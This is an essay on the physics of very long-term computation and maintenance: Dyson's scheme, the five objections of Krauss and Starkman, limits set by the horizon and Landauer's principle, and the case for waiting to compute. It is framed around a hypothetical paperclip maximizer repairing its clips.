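In 1999 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found five weaknesses in Dyson's scheme, one of which is that something has to keep working while the mind sleeps. Some of their five arguments depend on the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers had discovered the year before. But they argue more broadly that no conscious being could last forever in any universe that keeps expanding.

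Dyson wrote that it was "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored". He exchanged calculations with Krauss and Starkman by email for two years, and neither side conceded.

### Collecting energy forever

Dyson assumed that a civilization would have only a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman tried to prove this, because with an endless supply nobody would need to think slowly. They argue that matter thins out faster than any machine can extend its reach, and then consider other things a civilization might mine.

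Light thins out even faster than matter. When the universe doubles in width, the density of atoms falls by a factor of eight and the energy density of light by a factor of 16, because the expansion also stretches each wave. The best collector would be a black hole, whose target area grows as the square of its mass, so the more it has caught, the faster it catches more. If matter governs the expansion, the energy E of the hole grows at the rate

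dE/dt = γE²/t^(8/3)

where γ is a constant. The thinning of the light wins unless the hole starts with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

Another possible energy source is cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. They keep the same energy per metre however far space stretches them. A civilization could cut one and consume it from the loose end. But whatever allows a civilization to cut a string also allows the string to break by itself, for instance when black holes form along it, so the network would eventually disappear.

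If dark energy is constant, there is a definite limit to the energy that can be collected. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagined a shell of self-copying machines that spreads at nearly the speed of light, turns the matter it meets into radiation and beams the energy home. Beams from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume within the horizon could supply energy. The beams that did arrive would have lost seven eighths of their energy because the expansion of space stretches them on the way. That leaves about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, enough to run the bodies of ten billion people for 5 × 10^47 years. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, probes could reach about fifty times as much energy, but they would have to use most of it where they found it.

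The expansion itself may offer a way around the limit. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, considered universes that expand slightly faster in some directions than in others. If a lamp in such a universe sends out light of the same temperature in every direction, the light travelling along the fastest-stretching axis cools the most, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. In an open universe (infinite, with space curved so that it expands forever), this unevenness, however slight, can keep pace with the expansion instead of dying away. The total information processed could then grow without limit, even if the engine slowly became less efficient.

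The scheme works only in a particular kind of universe. Constant dark energy would smooth out the differences too quickly, and a flat universe full of ordinary matter would expand too slowly. Our universe would probably become something like the second kind if dark energy faded.

The calculation also covers a region that grows with the universe. The share of that region filled by a machine of fixed size would shrink in inverse proportion to the cube of the region's width, faster than Barrow and Hervik's formula allows efficiency to fall. The machine would have to keep growing too, so their result doesn't overturn Krauss and Starkman's limit on what a fixed amount of machinery can collect.

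### A lowest temperature

Dyson's scheme would let a mind think forever on a finite store of energy, because each moment of thought takes less energy than the one before. Constant dark energy limits this decrease, because it keeps empty space at about 10^-30 kelvin and a mind can't radiate its heat into surroundings as warm as itself. Once the mind is almost that cold, the energy per moment stops falling, so a finite store is enough for only a finite number of moments.

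A mind on Dyson's preferred schedule would become that cold at about 10^96 years. By then it would have had about 3 × 10^39 moments of thought, and its remaining fuel would be enough for twice that many more. If it kept sleeping for the same share of the time, it would have its last thought at about 3 × 10^96 years.

Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reports that Dyson accepted this argument for an accelerating universe but still disputed it for one that expands without accelerating. Dyson added that the observations could be wrong.

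Acceleration alone doesn't rule out endless thinking, however. Freese and Kinney calculated that if dark energy thins out over time but still speeds up the expansion, the horizon recedes and cools. If w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, stays fixed at any value above −1, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/t. Dyson's mind cools more slowly, so it always has somewhere colder to send its heat, and his calculation holds again.

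They also considered dark energy from a slowly changing field φ, with an energy density proportional to φ^n for some negative n. The horizon then cools as t^(−|n|/(4+|n|)). A mind can think forever on finite energy only if it cools faster than t^(−1/3). The horizon must cool even faster, which requires n to be below −2. With n = −4, for example, the horizon cools as t^(−1/2), which is fast enough. With n = −1 it cools as t^(−1/5), and the mind eventually runs out of fuel, as it would with constant dark energy.

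Barrow and Hervik expect information processing to end in universes like these. They were looking for an endless supply of fresh energy, while Freese and Kinney needed only a finite store that lasts, so both results can be true. But no measurement could show that w will stay above −1 forever. If w were below −1, the horizon would grow warmer and the limits on thought would be much tighter.

Better computers wouldn't help. Freese and Kinney made the very generous assumption that a quantum computer with 76 bits could do the work of an ordinary one with 10^23. That would cut the energy used per moment by an enormous factor, but an infinite total divided by any finite number is still infinite.

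Noyes and Lindesay propose getting around the minimum temperature by focusing radiation from the horizon onto a boiler, which would become hotter than the horizon and drive an engine. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, because lenses and mirrors cannot make a target hotter than the source that heats it.

### An alarm clock that must never fail

Krauss and Starkman raise four objections to Dyson's proposal, none of which requires dark energy. One is that the mind he describes sleeps for longer and longer periods, and something has to wake it.

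A clock that runs continuously has a minimum working temperature, as does a mind that never sleeps. It therefore always needs at least a fixed amount of power and eventually exhausts any finite store of energy.

A clock could avoid this by using energy only when it rings. Krauss and Starkman, in *fate of life*, describe one made of two small balls that drift towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. Slower balls give a longer sleep. But Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing both the position and the speed of a ball exactly, so after a time t, even a perfectly aimed ball of mass m has an uncertainty in its position of about

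√(ħt/m)

For a one-kilogram ball, this reaches a centimetre after 3 × 10^22 years. On Dyson's schedule, the average wait between moments becomes that long when the universe is about 10^50 years old. A heavier or wider ball would postpone the problem. Krauss and Starkman concede that some other clock might avoid the quantum limit forever, although nobody has designed one.

Krauss and Starkman also claim that ringing the alarm clock would eventually exhaust the energy supply. That doesn't follow from Dyson's assumptions. If each ring used energy in proportion to the temperature, as each thought does, the clock would add only a fixed percentage to the finite total used for thinking. Their claim depends on their later argument that a finite system can't keep making its energy steps smaller.

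The last objection is that every clock breaks, as Krauss told Brooks (1999) in *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*. A clock made from a finite number of particles has some chance of failing in any given year. If it failed with no conscious being awake to mend it, the mind would never wake up.

But several clocks could check one another by a fixed rule and rebuild any that stopped, so a conscious being isn't necessary. No finite number of clocks is safe forever, just as no finite number of copies of a file is, but a modest group would probably outlast the fuel.

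Krauss and Starkman apply the same objection to the mind itself. Contact with the surroundings helps to keep a stored bit stable and suppresses tunnelling, but a hibernating mind has to cut itself off from its surroundings, so random quantum jumps would eventually scramble it. Dyson answered that such jumps are unimportant in a cloud of free-floating dust grains that signal to one another with electric and magnetic fields. His answer does not cover a mind made of computer chips, which would still be vulnerable.

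### Losing contact with the sky

An object in space exchanges heat with the background radiation by absorbing and scattering photons. Without constant dark energy, the photons become so sparse that the object will only ever meet a finite number of them, and after the last one it has no heat bath.

Today, a free electron scatters a photon of background radiation about once every 4,000 years. If matter governed the universe's expansion from now on, the density of photons would fall as 1/t², and the electron would scatter about 3.6 million more photons. It would probably scatter the last one at around 5 × 10^16 years. The 10^42 electrons that Dyson allotted to human society would together scatter their last photon at around 5 × 10^58 years.

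Reversible computation avoids a minimum release of heat only if the computer works slowly and stays in equilibrium with its surroundings. A computer that has lost its heat bath can't do this. The society could still radiate, since a warm body can emit light into empty space.

It might bring its own heat bath. Bennett and colleagues describe, for a different purpose, a large insulating container that is empty except for radiation. The walls keep the photons in, so cosmic expansion can't thin them out. The bath would slowly warm as it absorbed waste heat, but it would suit a computer that produced very little.

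A related problem is that Dyson's radiator has to keep growing as the mind cools. Colder bodies emit longer waves, and his formula no longer applies when the waves are much longer than the radiator is wide. By 10^34 years, on his schedule, the mind would be emitting waves about 10 kilometres long, and a small radiator would lose heat much more slowly than he assumed.

Sandberg and colleagues point out that constant dark energy removes the problem of lost thermal contact, because radiation from the horizon never thins out and so provides a permanent heat bath. But dark energy also sets a minimum temperature, so a mind cannot keep reducing the energy it uses for each thought.

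The contact would be extremely weak, because the typical wavelength of horizon radiation is several times the distance to the horizon, and a planet-sized object hardly interacts with waves that long. Bennett and colleagues add that photons might have a very small mass. Experiments have only ruled out masses above about 10^-18 electronvolts, while a body at the de Sitter temperature has roughly 10^-34 electronvolts available for each photon. A mass far too small to measure would therefore stop the body from radiating light.

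### Running out of states

Krauss and Starkman regard their last argument as the most general. It applies with or without dark energy, and it doesn't depend on how a mind works, as long as thinking is a kind of computation.

Quantum mechanics allows an object of finite size to have only certain energy levels. A computation that erases information gives off heat, so it leaves the computer at a lower level than before. An infinite number of such computations would require an infinite number of levels. These could fit into a finite amount of energy if they got closer and closer together towards the bottom, but no object of finite size has levels like that, so the computer eventually reaches its lowest level and stops.

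A ball of iron a metre across shows how soon this could happen. It can't vibrate more slowly than about 2,500 times a second. One quantum of that vibration has as much energy as heat typically supplies at 1.2 × 10^-7 kelvin. Below that temperature the vibrations freeze, and the ball can no longer take in or give off heat through them. A mind on Dyson's schedule would be that cold after about 10^35 years.

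Dyson agreed that the argument is correct for any system of fixed size and any system that stores information in discrete states, which he called digital life. He denied that it applies to analog life, and his example was again Hoyle's cloud of dust. Each grain can be in its lowest energy state, with no internal heat, while the cloud still has a temperature T because the grains move at random. The cloud's width R grows as 1/T.

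In Dyson's estimate, the number of states grows as R^(3/2) because the volume a grain can move in grows as R³, while the range of its velocities in three dimensions shrinks as R^(−3/2). The range shrinks because typical speeds fall in proportion to the square root of the temperature.

The ladder gains rungs faster than the cloud climbs down it, and the cloud never reaches the bottom.

This answers the argument as Krauss and Starkman stated it, because their proof assumes a system of finite size. They mention that a radiating system would have to become less dense as the universe expands, which is what the cloud does. They responded that life is digital in the long run. Krauss also told Overbye that nobody knows whether a creature like the cloud can exist.

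A more serious weakness is that analog information is hard to repair. A machine can push a drifting bit back to 0 or 1 because those are the only correct values. If a memory consists of the exact position of a grain, every position is a possible memory, so a small error can't be distinguished from a slightly different memory. Dyson supported his case with a theorem of Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who found numbers that an ideal analog computer can produce and no digital computer can. But he acknowledged that the theorem doesn't show that analog life would survive better in the cold. The theorem also concerns ideal waves without noise.

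With constant dark energy, the cloud would also run out of room. Cooling from 300 kelvin to the lowest temperature would make it about 10^32 times wider, so a cloud that started a micrometre across, the size of a bacterium, would end up nearly as wide as the distance to the horizon.

Freese and Kinney argue instead that the longest wave that fits inside the horizon sets the lowest possible energy, so if the horizon recedes, longer waves fit and lower energy levels become available. In their view, the minimum energy is fixed only if the horizon stays where it is. They call this argument speculative and admit that a system that keeps gaining states may not really be finite. The argument also assumes that the mind can use waves as wide as the horizon, which again means growing with the universe.

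### The same thoughts again

Krauss and Starkman leave open one kind of endless existence. A computer that only moves data back and forth between its registers, without ever erasing any, could in principle run reversibly, with no minimum energy requirement. It would need a heat bath and a lot of time. They accept that this might be an existence, "even nirvana", but they don't think it makes sense to call it life.

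Krauss and Starkman give two reasons. Anything that observes its surroundings takes in new information, and if its memory is finite, it must eventually erase something to make room. A computer that takes in nothing new has only a finite number of possible arrangements and must eventually repeat them. For a memory of 10^23 bits, that number is about 10^(3 × 10^22), so the computer could run for an extremely long but still finite time before repeating itself.

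Whether this counts as life is a matter of definition, and Krauss and Starkman's claim that life must end depends partly on theirs. The definition makes no difference to upkeep, because repairing damage eventually requires erasing information. Endless reshuffling could be enough to run a clock or rehearse old plans, but not to keep repairing clips forever.

### With and without constant dark energy

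| Argument | If dark energy is constant | If dark energy fades |
|---|---|---|
| Only finite energy can be collected | Holds | Holds for machinery of limited size |
| There is a lowest temperature | Holds, and Dyson agrees | Fails if the horizon cools fast enough |
| The alarm clock fails | Holds, but fuel probably runs out first | Holds for a finite set of clocks |
| Contact with the background is lost | Fails in principle, though contact is very weak | Holds, unless the mind keeps its own heat bath |
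| A finite system runs out of states | Holds | Holds for anything of fixed size, unsettled for an expanding cloud |

If dark energy is constant, the first two arguments are enough to show that thinking must end, but only when combined. A mind with endless energy could think forever at the lowest temperature, and if there were no lowest temperature, a mind could make a finite supply of energy last forever.

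Even if dark energy fades, a mind of fixed size still has to stop thinking. We don't know whether a growing mind could continue, because nobody has shown how one that became an ever wider and thinner cloud would hold together, correct its errors and think. Krauss and Starkman also mention escapes such as wormholes or newly created "baby" universes, but describe them as vastly more speculative than the rest of their paper.

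### What the limits mean for the clips

These arguments limit how many erasures and repairs anyone can carry out, but not how long an untended object lasts.

Dyson described what becomes of a digital system once it is much colder than its smallest energy step. It can still store information in its frozen states, but it can't process any, so by his definition it is dead. A paperclip in that condition is in perfect order. (It isn't quite safe, because its atoms can still tunnel.)

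Suppose protons are stable and only tunnelling damages a one-gram clip drifting in the cold. By Dyson's estimate, each of its 10^22 atoms changes places about once in 10^65 years, so one of them moves about every 10^43 years. A tool that used 10^-18 joules to put each atom back would use up a gram of hydrogen fuel in about 10^73 years. The clip would keep its shape for longer than that without repairs, because an atom needs about 10^13 jumps, or 10^78 years, to end up a millimetre away.

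The agent would do better to wait until the clip began to lose its shape and then recast it. If it did this once every 10^77 years, the same gram of fuel would last for about 6 × 10^85 years. After the fuel ran out, the clip would still last as long as a new clip that nobody maintains.

Krauss and Starkman expect their limits to become important only after 10^50 to 10^100 years, and they name the instability of matter as one of the problems that might come first. If protons last only about as long as the shortest lifetime that experiments still allow, the clips will be gone long before then.

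## How much computation is possible, and is it better done early or late?

If dark energy is constant, no one can erase more than a finite number of bits. Gurses calculates a maximum of about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations over all time for everyone inside one cosmic horizon. An agent with a particular supply of matter would get far fewer. That number may depend on when the agent computes, because the universe is cooling and, by Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Some researchers conclude that a civilization should sleep for hundreds of billions of years before doing its computing, while others think it would gain nothing by waiting.

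### The ceiling

The maximum comes from the entropy of the horizon. Physicists assign entropy to black holes because otherwise anyone could destroy entropy by throwing something hot into one. The same reasoning applies to the cosmic horizon, since matter that crosses it takes its entropy out of sight. Either kind of horizon has an entropy proportional to its area A:

S = kA/4ℓ²

where ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. A horizon 17 billion light-years away has an area of about 3 × 10^53 square metres, so its entropy is about 3 × 10^122 k. One bit is k ln 2, which gives roughly 5 × 10^122 bits.

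Every erasure moves at least one bit of entropy into the surroundings, so the number of erasures can't exceed the entropy the surroundings can absorb. According to *Positive vacuum energy and the N-bound*, no observer in a universe with constant dark energy can see more entropy than the horizon has when space is empty. Adding matter doesn't raise the total, because matter makes the horizon smaller. *Unbounded entropy in spacetimes with positive cosmological constant* explains that empty space is the final state of such a universe, and no earlier state can have more entropy.

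The limit of 5 × 10^122 operations applies to each horizon separately. Once expansion has isolated the clusters of galaxies, each will have its own horizon, and the entropy of the universe as a whole may be unlimited. An agent that counts clips everywhere could therefore exceed 5 × 10^122 operations in principle, but each cluster would run out of fuel long before reaching the limit for its own horizon.

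*Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) gives the minimum heat released by erasing a bit at the horizon's temperature as proportional to the expansion rate H, and the horizon's information capacity as proportional to 1/H². As H falls, erasing a bit takes less energy and the horizon can hold more information, until both quantities level off when only dark energy is left. The calculation assumes that the surroundings are at the horizon's temperature, which won't be true for about a trillion years because the sky is now some 10^30 times hotter.

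### Why real budgets are smaller

Reaching the ceiling would require turning all the energy inside the horizon, about 10^70 joules, into heat at the de Sitter temperature. In the long run, nearly all of that energy is dark energy, which can't serve as fuel. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, estimates that the matter now inside the horizon, including dark matter, is equivalent to at most 4.6 × 10^69 joules. At the de Sitter temperature, that would be enough to erase about 2 × 10^122 bits.

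Most of this matter will recede out of reach before anyone can collect it. The 3.5 × 10^67 joules that Krauss and Starkman thought a single collector could gather would be enough for 1.35 × 10^120 erasures, a few hundred times fewer than the ceiling. They also considered having machines compute where the matter is and send only the results home. Each machine would have a limited time before home passed out of reach, and the total would be about a sixth as large. Repair machines avoid both losses because they can use fuel where they find it and don't have to send results home.

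These figures assume that the computer runs at the temperature of the coldest possible sky, but a working computer has to be warmer than the sky to lose heat. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much warmer. For a spherical civilization of radius r that uses power P,

T⁴ = P/(4πσr²) + T_sky⁴

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. More power means a higher temperature, so each erasure takes more energy. Once the sky is cold enough to ignore, the number of erasures from a fixed store of energy is proportional to P^(−1/4). Using the energy 10,000 times more slowly gives ten times as many.

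### The case for waiting

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations are aestivating, the biological term for staying dormant through a hot season. Once the sky has cooled to the de Sitter temperature, each joule will allow 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it does today. By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy in the far future would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

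Starting early and computing at a steady pace doesn't help much, because the number of erasures per joule grows exponentially, so nearly all the computation comes from the energy used at the end. If the sky cooled forever, the civilization would always have a reason to wait longer and would never compute anything. But the sky stops cooling at the de Sitter temperature, and waiting brings no benefit after that.

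Their examples use a supercluster of galaxies with a radius of about 160 million light-years and assume that 2 × 10^45 kilograms of matter is converted entirely into energy.

| Plan | Temperature | Power | Time to use the fuel | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 10^80 as published, but about 10^90 from the other figures |
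| Run at an intermediate temperature | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| Run as cold as possible | 10^-30 K | 10^-75 W | About 10^130 years | 10^115 |

The published figure of 10^80 looks like a slip. The plan uses 1.8 × 10^62 joules in total, and erasing a bit at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin takes about 7 × 10^-29 joules, so the energy is enough for 2.5 × 10^90 erasures.

The intermediate plan uses a temperature of 10^-8 kelvin because stored bits would then fail mainly through tunnelling, so further cooling would no longer make memory more reliable. The sky will be that cold in roughly 300 billion years. Under the coldest plan, the civilization would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit.

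The intermediate plan has a serious problem, because it would run more than 500 billion times longer than the other plan assumes protons last. If protons do decay after 10^33 years, a civilization using 10^10 watts would manage only about 3 × 10^81 erasures before its fuel disappeared, a billionth of what it would get by burning the fuel faster. The decays would also unavoidably release heat, which would probably keep the machinery well above 10^-8 kelvin. The two colder plans therefore make sense only if protons are stable or last enormously longer than 10^33 years.

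The size of the supercluster is doubtful too. Sandberg and colleagues quote a criterion by which a structure this wide needs about 7.5 × 10^47 kilograms to hold together against cosmic expansion, but they list a supercluster's mass as only 3.3 × 10^47 kilograms. A civilization confined to a smaller region would have less surface area for radiating heat. With a tenth of the radius and the same power, it would be about three times as hot and could perform about a third as many erasures.

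### Why the waste need not go into the sky

Bennett and colleagues think the argument for waiting goes wrong at an earlier step. It assumes that fuel supplies work but can't take up entropy, so all the entropy from erasures has to go into the sky. They built a model in which this is true, where the fuel store has very few possible states, separated by enormous energy gaps. In that model, waiting does allow more computation.

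Real matter can take up entropy, as the clip with one hot half and one cold half could until its temperature evened out. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whether it is used now or in a trillion years, however warm the sky is.

Sandberg and colleagues recognised that erasures could draw on an ordered store of something other than energy. They set this aside because such a store would have to be made, which takes work, unless one already existed. The reply is that the universe is full of such stores, since stars, planets and gas clouds are far from equilibrium with each other.

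An agent that lets its waste heat escape into today's sky loses the work that heat could have done later. Bennett and colleagues compare this to a civilization that "eats the seed corn". If the agent instead keeps the heat in an insulated store, the heat can drive an engine when the sky is colder, so early erasures don't reduce the number of later ones.

They conclude that waiting helps only after the agent has met two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop every process that wastes negentropy. It must also have brought that matter to a single temperature, so that no differences remain to exploit. Until then it has a reason to hurry, because stars it doesn't control keep shining into space. Even cold, inert matter would be worth taking, because insulated containers of radiation made from it would give the agent another place to put entropy.

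I think this rebuttal is right about the thermodynamic limit, but the engineering would be hard. The agent has to work almost without friction and store its waste heat for a trillion years without leaks. If it can't, any heat it radiates today supports less computation than the same heat would later.

### Acting once or in steps

Suppose the agent has met both conditions. Everything it owns is at one temperature, T_R, and the sky cools below that to T. An engine can now run on the heat that flows from the agent's matter to the sky. When a small amount of heat dQ leaves the matter at a temperature T′, the engine can turn a fraction 1 − T/T′ of it into work. Adding this up while the matter cools from T_R to T, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of bits it can erase:

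N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the matter by one degree, and the formula treats it as constant. The factor C/(k ln 2) is a convenient unit, equal to about 5 × 10^22 bits for a gram of iron at room temperature.

If the agent acts once, after the sky has become ten times colder, it gets 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7 units. If it acts twice, each time after the sky has cooled by a factor of √10, it gets 1.01 units each time, or 2.0 in total. The table gives the totals for more steps over the same tenfold drop.

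| Number of equal-ratio steps | Total erasure, in units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.027 |
| Continuous | 0 |

The engine yields more in total if the agent waits for the sky to cool further before each use. When the sky has cooled by a small fraction x, the engine yields only about x²/2 units. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but cuts the yield of each to a quarter, so the total halves. An agent that acts continuously loses all its heat to the sky and gets almost nothing from the engine, because the sky is never noticeably colder than the agent's own matter.

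For a drop by a factor of 10^30, a single action at the end yields about 10^30 units. Sandberg and colleagues' multiplier is therefore correct for a civilization with nothing left but uniform heat. Even this may be too simple because, as Bennett and colleagues warn, their model and the argument it criticises both treat the sky as an unlimited heat bath, although any finite volume will eventually contain very few photons.

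Computing produces entropy through friction as well as erasure. For a step that takes time t, friction produces a/t. Faults arrive at a steady rate, so slower steps let in more of them, and correcting those adds bt. The total, a/t + bt, is smallest when t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). If faults became 100 times rarer, the best pace would be ten times slower and each step would produce a tenth as much entropy. An agent might therefore postpone some computing until supernovae have stopped and cosmic rays have faded, though thick shielding would achieve much the same now.

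### Colder places than the sky

An agent that can move somewhere colder doesn't have to wait for the whole sky to cool. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, suggests that advanced civilizations would put their computers in the outskirts of planetary systems. At r times the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object that absorbs and emits equally well has a temperature of about 278/√r kelvin, which is 28 kelvin at r = 100 and 12 kelvin at r = 550. A computer at 10 kelvin can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin. Garrett proposes looking for the faint glow of such computers with submillimetre telescopes.

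Cold computers need very large radiators, because the area required per watt grows as 1/T⁴. A thin panel that radiates from both sides needs about 0.001 square metres per watt at 300 kelvin, 11 at 30 and 425 at 12. Garrett discusses the astronomer Jason Wright's earlier finding that a civilization short of material should run hot. The computing rate of a complete shell around a star grows only as the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the material. Garrett answers that running hot gives the most computing per kilogram, but running cold gives the most per joule.

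A paperclip maximizer would be short of both, and any mass it used for radiators could not be made into clips. But the clips could radiate some of the heat, since a cloud of thin steel wires has a large surface area.

Large black holes are much colder than anything in a planetary system. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin. Gurses notes that heat dropped into a black hole raises its entropy by the amount of heat divided by the black hole's temperature. In principle, each joule sent there today could carry away about 4 × 10^16 times as much entropy as a joule sent into the sky. But heat at that temperature consists of waves longer than the black hole is wide, so getting rid of heat this way would be extremely slow.

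### What the largest computer could search

Some problems would be too large even for a computer with the energy of the whole horizon. Suppose an agent has to find the one right answer among 2^n possibilities, and can recognise it but has no other information about it. An ordinary computer has to try the possibilities one at a time, and erases about one bit per try. The horizon allows 5 × 10^122 operations, which is enough to try every possibility only up to n = 407.

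A quantum computer can do better with a method called Grover's algorithm, which needs only about 2^(n/2) steps. The steps are reversible, so Landauer's principle hardly limits them. Riedinger found that energy limits them in another way. To succeed with probability P in time t, the machine needs work of at least

W = (ħ/t) × √(2^n P − 1)

This is a trade between work and time. A machine that can take twice as long needs half the work.

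Riedinger applied the formula to a machine powered by all the matter inside the horizon, running for 10^14 years, until the last stars go out. It would be guaranteed to find an answer of up to about 830 bits, roughly the information in a hundred typed characters. Running it ten times as long would add fewer than seven bits, so it would reach only about 1,400 bits by 10^100 years. The calculation leaves out errors, and correcting each one would take at least one erasure.

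An agent therefore could not design a repair machine by trying every possible set of instructions, unless the instructions were very short. It would have to use physics to rule out most of them, or improve designs that already nearly work. The limit applies only to blind search, and most engineering problems offer many clues that narrow the search.

### Time dilation adds no fuel

Relativity seems to offer a way around all these limits. A fast traveller ages less than someone who stays at home, so a mind could leave its computer running, travel at close to the speed of light and return, after a trip that was short by its own clock, to find a million years of results.

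*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) shows that heat limits how much computing time a traveller can gain by accelerating. To an accelerating traveller, empty space appears warm, at a temperature proportional to the acceleration. If the traveller can survive only up to a temperature T, then on a trip that lasts a time τ by its own clock, the computer can run for at most e^(πkTτ/ħ) times as long. In a universe with constant dark energy, this ratio levels off on long trips at T divided by the de Sitter temperature. For a traveller that can survive 300 kelvin, the ratio levels off at about 10^32.

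But even an enormous time-dilation ratio only shortens the traveller's wait and does not increase the number of bits the computer at home can erase. That computer still uses its own fuel at a rate set by its own clock, and the lowest temperature its sky reaches is the same.

Some solutions of Einstein's equations appear to let a computer run for an infinite time. A traveller who falls into a rotating black hole could, in theory, receive signals from the infinite future of a computer outside before reaching a second, inner horizon. Borsten and Kim reply that the black hole would evaporate first unless hot radiation surrounded it, and that this radiation would eventually destroy the computer. They also expect the inner horizon to destroy the traveller. Their results don't cover a mind sent as a radio signal, which would experience no time on the way, but neither method would give the computer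 more fuel.

An agent could instead put its clips on the fast ship, so that they decay more slowly by outside clocks. Doubling a clip's life this way takes kinetic energy equal to the energy in the clip's mass. The same energy could in principle make a second clip, and cosmic expansion would gradually slow the moving one down.

### When to repair

Bennett and colleagues note that their argument isn't specific to computing. It applies equally to a civilization that wants to arrange matter in a particular way, such as into a work of art the size of a galaxy, if friction is the only unavoidable loss. Filling the universe with paperclips is that kind of project. Putting back one displaced atom takes at least 73 bits of negentropy no matter when the agent does it, so the agent doesn't have to leave clips unrepaired now to have enough negentropy for repairs later.

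Repairing in batches does save negentropy, because finding a hole yields less information when holes are common. This saving is unrelated to the sky. If the agent waits until one atom in a hundred is out of place, each repair takes only about 8 bits. At today's cosmic-ray flux, that much damage takes about 30 billion years to build up. Batching makes sense if the clips still count as clips in the meantime.

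A colder sky would help real tools little. A tool that spends 10^-18 joules on each atom already uses far more than the minimum. Cooling would lower that minimum, but it wouldn't change the strength of the bonds between iron atoms. Only machines that recover nearly all the energy they handle could gain the factor of 10^30.

Even with such a wasteful tool, the agent would have enough energy for a great many repairs. The solid bodies in the supercluster that Sandberg and colleagues describe have a mass of 3.9 × 10^42 kilograms, enough for about 4 × 10^45 one-gram clips if all of it could become steel. The 1.8 × 10^62 joules in their example would be enough to put back every atom in those clips about 5 × 10^12 times. At today's rate of cosmic-ray damage, the energy would last about 10^25 years, a million times longer than the galaxies will. If the agent could only fuse its fuel, not convert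 it entirely into energy, the fuel would last about 10^23 years.

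## Would a paperclip maximizer keep a mind running?

An agent with enough energy for 10^25 years of repairs could also power a great deal of thought. Dyson wanted thought to last because he valued it for its own sake, but a paperclip maximizer values only paperclips. It should keep a mind running, as it would an oven or a radiator, only if the mind adds more object-years than the same material would in another form.

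### What a mind costs

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a general rule for such choices, the resource balance principle. He argues that an agent should divide its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every subsystem. If a joule would achieve more in one subsystem than in another, the agent gains by moving it there.

Omohundro doesn't discuss upkeep, but the principle extends to it easily. The agent should keep a mind running as long as

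g − h > c

Here g is the share of all future object-years that the agent expects the mind to save, and h is the share it expects the mind to lose through its own mistakes. The share that the mind's matter and energy would provide if used instead as extra clips, or as fuel for repairs that follow a fixed rule, is c. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving half the clips gives g = 0.0005.

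Keeping a mind running would use a tiny share of the agent's matter. A mind that uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, would need 6 × 10^42 joules to run for 10^34 years. The agent could get that energy by fusing about four Jupiters' worth of hydrogen into iron. The solid bodies in the supercluster that Sandberg and colleagues describe have 500 trillion times as much mass as that hydrogen. Even a mind that used 10^10 watts, the output of a large power station, would need hydrogen equal to only a millionth of the mass of those bodies. Most of the fuel would remain as iron, so the agent would mainly lose the years in which that iron could already have been paperclips.

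The larger mind would therefore be worth running if it did no harm and raised the chance of saving the whole stock by one in a million. The resources needed to run the last mind are not, alone, a good reason to switch it off. The choice depends almost entirely on whether the mind would prevent more losses than it caused.

The energy the mind uses is still a good reason to keep it small. Doubling its size doubles c but probably adds much less to g, so the agent should shrink the mind until the last watt spent on thought saves as much as it would as fuel. A small monitoring mind would be very different from the world of science and play that Arun imagines.

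Keeping a mind running makes much less sense if the clips are scattered. If one-gram clips drift apart until each is alone inside its own cosmological horizon, a mind can protect only the clip beside it. Building a one-tonne machine to guard that clip would use enough material to make a million clips.

### How the goal changes the answer

An agent that counts every clip ever made doesn't need a mind to guard its clips, but if recast clips count as new ones, a mind could help it recast them more efficiently. A 20-watt mind uses the energy of one recasting, 1,300 joules, every 65 seconds, so its improvements would have to yield about half a million extra clips a year to make up for the energy it uses.

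At first, a paperclip maximizer can easily recover the energy it uses for thinking. With 1.8 × 10^62 joules in store, a year of thought needs to raise efficiency by only 4 parts in 10^54 to save as much energy as it uses. The same improvement saves less energy when less fuel remains, which is why Omohundro expects agents to look for efficiency improvements early. Eventually the agent should stop thinking and leave the work to a machine. If recast paperclips don't count, it can stop thinking as soon as the raw material runs out.

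An agent that counts the clips on a particular date may need a mind until shortly before then, when it should turn the mind into clips.

The rest of the comparison uses the object-years reading, which sets no such date.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

The best reason to keep a mind running seems to be that a fixed rule can't handle damage its designer didn't anticipate. The agent might be wrong about proton decay or dark energy, and a mind could notice the error and change the plan.

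The mind doesn't have to stay awake. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a dormant civilization could leave automatic explorers at work and read their reports when it woke. They expect that a mature civilization would learn little by staying awake and that there would be few outside events in the far future.

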